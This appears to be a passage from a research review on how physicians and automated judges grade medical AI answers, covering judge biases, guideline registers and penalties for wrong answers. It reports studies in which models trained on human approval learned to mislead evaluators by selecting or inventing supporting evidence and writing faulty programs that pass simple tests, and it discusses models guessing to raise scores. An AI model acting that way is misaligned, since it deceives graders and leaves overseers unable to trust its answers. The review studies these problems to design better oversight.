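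Several features of the study make these results less certain. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also compared the reasons. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 produced the reference verdicts by applying the physicians' criteria, and any answer that met fewer than 75% of them counted as incomplete. Clinicians gave the MedExpert verdicts, on which the judges did worst (0.49 to 0.56). But the later re-examination of MedExpert's factual errors found that clinicians miss things too, so some of the judges' extra objections may have been reasonable.

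The judges did much better on HealthBench when given the physicians' criteria, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference verdicts. The result is evidence that models agree with one another about whether an answer meets a stated criterion, which is much easier than finding an omission without such criteria.

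### Recognising a replaced document

Checking whether an answer is current would be easier if the judge had a register of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* examines what happens when such a register has gaps. It uses internet standards, numbered documents that specify how computers exchange data. Their publisher keeps an exact index of replacements, so the researchers did not have to decide which documents were still in force.

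They took 48 replacements from the index and wrote four answers for each. Each answer responds to a question about what applied on a given date by citing one document.

| Document cited | Date in the question | Should the judge object? |
|---|---|---|
| One that a newer document has replaced | After the replacement | Yes |
| The newer document | After the replacement | No |
| The replaced document | Before the replacement | No |
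| An older document that a newer one has updated but not replaced | After the update | No |

The last three answers are controls. A judge that objected to every old document would do well on the first answer but fail the third. In a pilot, Qwen2.5-32B did almost exactly this. It caught 42 of the 48 replaced documents but also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. In medicine, such a judge would fault a doctor for following the 2010 guidelines in 2010. A judge that objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject would fail the fourth answer. The 2025 American heart attack guideline is a medical parallel, because a November 2025 correction amended it without replacing it.

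The researchers counted a catch only if the judge flagged the document as replaced. This rule matters because three of the four judges in the main test each objected to at least 19 of the 48 answers that cited the right new document. Almost none of these objections were about whether the document was current.

The judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs they also received a line from the register. With a complete register, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced documents, but a simple program that looked up each document would have caught them all.

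The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught, and how often it wrongly objected to the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated. The judges had both texts in every run.

| Judge | Caught, texts only | Caught, incomplete register | Caught, register with warning | False alarms, texts only | False alarms, incomplete register | False alarms, register with warning |
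|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete register than with no register. Nearly all the misses were answers that the judge passed without objection. Changing the register's wording from "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not solve the problem. With the new wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 6, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and Gemma caught 0. The drop also recurred when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, though the two halves overlapped.

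Warning the judges that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of them, although the improvement for Claude was not statistically significant. The warning also restored most of the false alarms. The register was correct about documents that newer ones had only updated, so a judge that weighed it against the texts for each document should not have flagged more of them. The warning seems to have made the judges rely on the texts and largely ignore the register.

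The researchers also gave the judges a way to report that the register and the texts conflicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 documents, while the other judges used it for three or fewer. Part of the problem for Gemini was therefore that the original reply format had no option for reporting such a conflict.

Medicine is probably harder than this test in several respects:

- No single register covers every medical society and country. Real gaps are also unlikely to be random. Recent replacements are the most likely to be missing, and a judge is least likely to have learned of these in training.
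- The test covers only the replacement of whole documents, whereas a medical guideline often changes a few recommendations and keeps the rest.
- Most of the replacements had nearly the same title as the old document, which made them easier to recognise. Among the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro 11, Claude Opus 4.5 7 and Gemma 2. A medical society that merges two guidelines under a new title would create a similar difficulty.
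- An abstract may leave out the relevant advice, as that of the 2025 American guideline does for beta-blockers.

The figures therefore should not be read as rates for medical judges, but the same precaution makes sense in both fields. A test designer could run the judge once with the texts alone and once with the register, then send every disagreement to a physician. With GPT-5.5, the two runs would have disagreed on 24 of the 192 answers, leaving the physician an eighth of them to review. Of these 24, 15 cited a replaced document and 9 were correct. Both runs would have missed only one replaced document.

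### Marks for hedged answers

A judge model might identify the right advice and still mark it down for its cautious wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an early test called EMBER. The researchers added hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to general knowledge questions, without changing the facts. The judges had reference answers and only had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

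| Judge | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they contained a hedge. With both effects included, it would have scored the same 1,000 answers at 81% without hedges and 64% with them, when 84% were correct. GPT-4 Turbo did not show this bias on these answers, so automated judges do not inevitably have it. Hedging barely affected human graders, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

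The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced that to 22.8%.

These questions had settled answers, so the hedges were unnecessary. But the right answer to the beta-blocker question includes uncertainty, and a judge with the same bias could rank the overclaiming answer above the conditional one.

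Newer evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues report that judges in medical studies have treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. Outside medicine, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a human annotator at judging whether models had abstained. They disagreed on 16 answers (16%), and GPT-4o-mini labeled 10 of these as abstentions when the human did not. That is too few to establish a bias, but this kind of error could lower a careful model's score. A judge that read "the trials do not fully agree" as a refusal to answer would give no credit for an accurate description of the evidence.

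A specific rubric may reduce the risk. If one criterion is that the answer should mention the trials' conflicting results, the judge has to check for that hedge and award a point if it is there.

### The case for automated judges

Automated judges cost less than physicians and can apply the same instructions to every model. They also let a developer rerun a whole test after each change to a model.

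They also often agree well with experts. In the 13 studies for which Li and colleagues compared agreement rates, judges and experts agreed on 66 to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported it, with a median of 0.78. These medians are higher than the figures for physicians marking HealthBench answers (77.5% agreement and a kappa of about 0.37), but the tasks were different and often easier, such as rating the quality of medical images.

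A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the experts' view is defined. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. When experts have good reasons to differ, reducing their ratings to a single correct label can lead a test designer to choose the wrong judge. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), a judge chosen this way can perform up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

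A language model that agrees with human graders on ordinary material may agree with them less on subtle errors. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Outdated advice may be similarly hard to grade, because it can differ from current advice by a single word or threshold.

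Physicians can correct for a judge's errors without reading every answer. They mark a sample to find out how often the judge approves good answers (g) and bad ones (b). The true share of good answers is then:

True share = (share approved − b) / (g − b)

Suppose the judge approves 95% of current answers and 30% of superseded ones. If 60% of a model's answers are current and the rest are superseded, the judge will approve 69% overall. The formula recovers the true figure, since (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.60.

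This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the model being tested as on the sample. Suppose a second model's answers are also current 60% of the time, but the model shares the judge's outdated knowledge, so the judge approves 60% of its superseded answers. The judge then approves 81% of its answers overall, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimate of 78% current. The physicians therefore need to mark a new sample for each model, and again whenever a relevant guideline changes.

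## Whether graders who cannot check reward confident error

Physicians and automated judges both miss errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise. If they missed confident and cautious errors equally often, their scores would be inaccurate but would not favour either style. The worry is that confident errors pass more easily, and that developers then unintentionally build models that make more of them. The argument has four premises:

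1. Medical answers contain claims that the grader cannot check.
2. Graders judge such claims by how fluent and confident the answer sounds and whether it cites sources.
3. Developers use the graders' scores to train models or to choose between them.
4. Models trained or chosen this way sound right more often without being right more often.

Suppose a physician grades two models on 100 questions and can check the answers to 70 of them. Both models are right on 56 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30. On the remaining 15, the cautious model says it doesn't know, while the bluffing model gives a confident wrong answer. If the physician approves every confident answer she can't check and a third of the admissions of ignorance, the cautious model scores 76 and the bluffing model scores 86, because its 15 unnoticed errors count as correct.

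### Graders who know less than the model

Cotra (2021) used medical advice to introduce this problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about illness and might have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had got it.

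She proposed studying this with an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less knowledgeable group trains the model, with aids such as a second model that explains technical terms or summarises research. The experts take no part in the training and are used only to judge the result. For the beta-blocker question, medical students could use such aids to grade chatbots, and cardiologists could then check the students' marks.

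In a comment on Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader warned that human feedback tends to produce "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Researchers still use the design she proposed. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model for software they could not check themselves.

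Simple aids for graders have had disappointing results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

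Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

In medicine, this advantage is shrinking. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected diagnostic and treatment tasks, though mostly with simulated patients. A physician who would have done worse than the model may still be able to check its answer against a guideline, but its reasoning is harder to check. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians were much less confident in judging how well a model had justified its triage advice than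 in judging whether its answers were safe. The first premise is therefore true of some claims, and the number depends on the grader's knowledge, time and reference material.

### What graders go by when they cannot check

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined datasets that developers had used to train models, in which people had marked the better of two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). The raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. But in a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so removing a hedge is enough to make an answer seem certain.

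The raters only slightly disliked hedges, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. A reward model trained on such ratings showed a clearer difference, with average scores of 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedged wording. These ratings and models date from 2023 or earlier and were not specifically medical.

Citations can also influence people who do not check them. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of chatbots with web search preferred answers with more citations. Citations that did not support the claim raised preference almost as much (coefficient 0.27) as those that did (0.29).

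Experts who could open the sources behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Citing a wider range of sources raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points. The four automated judges, which could not open the sources, favoured a wider range more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

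The closest medical evidence comes from *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians submitted their own questions, compared answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one, producing 1,571 preferences. They gave a reason for only 153. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804. After Wu and colleagues accounted for other features, length and the presence of citations no longer had a significant effect, but bold text and lists did. Adjusting for style barely changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after, which is good evidence that formatting did not decide it. However, the researchers did not adjust for how confident the answers sounded or check whether the preferred answers were right.

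Automated judges may rely more on style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinical judges tended to favour AI-written answers over human ones, partly because of the answers' length and style. The second premise therefore seems strongest for lay users and automated judges, and weaker for experts with access to the sources.

### What happens when developers train on approval

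The third premise is the least controversial, since post-training uses ratings of answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy tests encourage models to guess. They write that developers effectively optimise test scores when choosing training data, architectures and algorithms.

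Even a doctor's approval may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed draft answers to patients and edited only 34 of 144. Most drafts were good, but the doctors said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when it differed from their own practice. A developer who treated every unedited answer as correct would train the next model on some advice that the doctors would not have given.

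The best evidence for the fourth premise is older and not medical. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to earn approval and then had people judge the answers. Some evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct, and others had ten minutes to judge a computer program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

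| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests of the program | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

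Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators usually ran.

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce more convincing errors, but it does not measure how often this happens in medicine. The evaluators lacked time rather than knowledge, and the payment scheme for programming deliberately discouraged them from reporting 50% confidence. Some might otherwise have admitted they could not tell. A medical version of the experiment would train one model on physicians' quick approvals and another on carefully checked answers, then compare the errors that physicians miss.

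Results for newer models are mixed. Post-training worsened calibration in the open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.5's stated confidence still separated right from wrong medical answers fairly well.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Guessing can raise a model's score even when the grader knows every answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it scores higher on average if it always guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

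Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and include the scoring rule in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

Expected score = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, a test designer sets t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to:

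L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the 2026 version corrects this.) A model that is 90% likely to be right gains an average of 0.6 points by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses an average of 0.6.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 60% chance on another 40. One answers every question, and the other answers only when its confidence is above 75%.

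| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78 | 12 |
| Answers only above 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but not the ability to judge when it should. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 72% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.12 points per question.

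Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with short factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. It reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It improved the score at every penalty under the stated scoring rules.

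Smaller models may react to the wording of the rule more than to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at t = 0.75. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model bases its abstentions on how likely it is to be right.

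Patients don't tell a model how its answers will be scored, so it is also useful to penalize wrong answers without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It subtracts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the system is about 80% confident or more.

### Why medical answers resist the rule

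The scoring rule treats each answer as right, wrong or "I don't know". The conditional answer about beta-blockers contains at least eight claims. If each were 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all eight were right would be about 66%. With t = 0.75, "I don't know" would therefore have a higher expected score than an answer that would help the patient.

A grader could score each claim separately, but would then penalise a wrong trial date as heavily as wrong advice to stop a drug. Setting each penalty according to the claim's possible harm would require a medical judgement for each one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore the size of an error, and that hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question can also express uncertainty. When the evidence is divided, there may also be no agreement on what counts as right.

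The penalty also works only when the grader notices the error. Suppose she recognises every right answer but catches only a share d of the wrong ones, and gives the rest full marks. Answering then pays above a lower level of confidence:

Effective threshold = 1 − (1 − t)/d

With t = 0.75, a grader who catches half of the errors lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. If she catches a quarter or fewer, guessing never has a negative expected score, despite the 3-point penalty. The rule therefore does not solve the problem of graders who cannot check answers.

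### When graders reward caution instead

A rubric can give points for stating uncertainty instead of for confidence, as some HealthBench criteria do, but graders may agree that a hedge is present without knowing whether it is warranted.

Rubrics can also fail to reward honesty. WildBench was the only test in the 2025 review by Kalai and colleagues that could give partial credit for "I don't know". That reply may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer containing invented facts.

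Giving graders references is a better-supported safeguard, since correct references greatly improved GPT-4o's grading. Searching for evidence is less reliable than receiving a checked reference, because some people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after searching.

Graders can also reward too much caution. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have outscored all four leading models under the 3-point penalty. A grader who gave credit for any caveat would reward a model that attached the same disclaimer to every answer. The four-premise argument is therefore too narrow if it predicts only confident error. Graders who cannot check an answer may reward any visible feature they take as a sign of quality, such as a firm tone, a long list of citations or a show of modesty.

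### Remedies for graders

Four remedies would make it harder for an unchecked claim to earn full marks. The middle column of the table lists existing related research, and the last column is a proposal for medical grading.

| Remedy | Related work | Proposal for medical graders |
|---|---|---|
| A "cannot verify" mark | Automated judges could report that a register and the texts conflicted, but only one of four did so often | Send claims with this mark to a specialist instead of counting them as right |
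| A source and date for each judgement | Epstein stored them for answer keys, and Zhao and colleagues linked rubric criteria to versions of sources | Have the grader record the passage that supports each mark |
| Planted superseded claims | Researchers planted errors in AI advice to physicians and tested automated judges with replaced internet standards | Measure how many outdated recommendations each grader catches |
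| Separate scores for content and tone | Jiang and colleagues' rubric scores uncertainty separately, and Wu and colleagues adjusted rankings for formatting | Have one grader check the claims and another judge the wording |

A "cannot verify" mark helps only if graders will use it. Test designers would have to pay them the same for an honest "cannot verify" as for a verdict, and some graders would probably overuse it to save time. Requiring a source and date would expose some guesses, but graders would still have to confirm that the source is current.

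Even when graders score content and tone separately, a confident tone may influence the content score. One way to check is to give different graders plain and hedged versions of the same answer. If the content scores differ, tone has affected them. Researchers have used this method with automated judges on general knowledge questions, and it would suit physician graders too.

The most direct way to measure the problem is to plant outdated recommendations among ordinary answers and count how many a grader catches. If a physician catches 15 of 20, her detection rate is 75%, but with so few claims the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The test also needs planted current recommendations as controls, to identify graders who reject everything.

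If graders catch 75% of errors, a 3-point penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence instead of the intended 75%. Raising the penalty to about 4.3 points would restore the 75% threshold. This correction fails if the tested model's errors are harder to spot than the planted ones. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on approval can make errors harder to spot, so designers should include real errors from the newest model among the planted claims.
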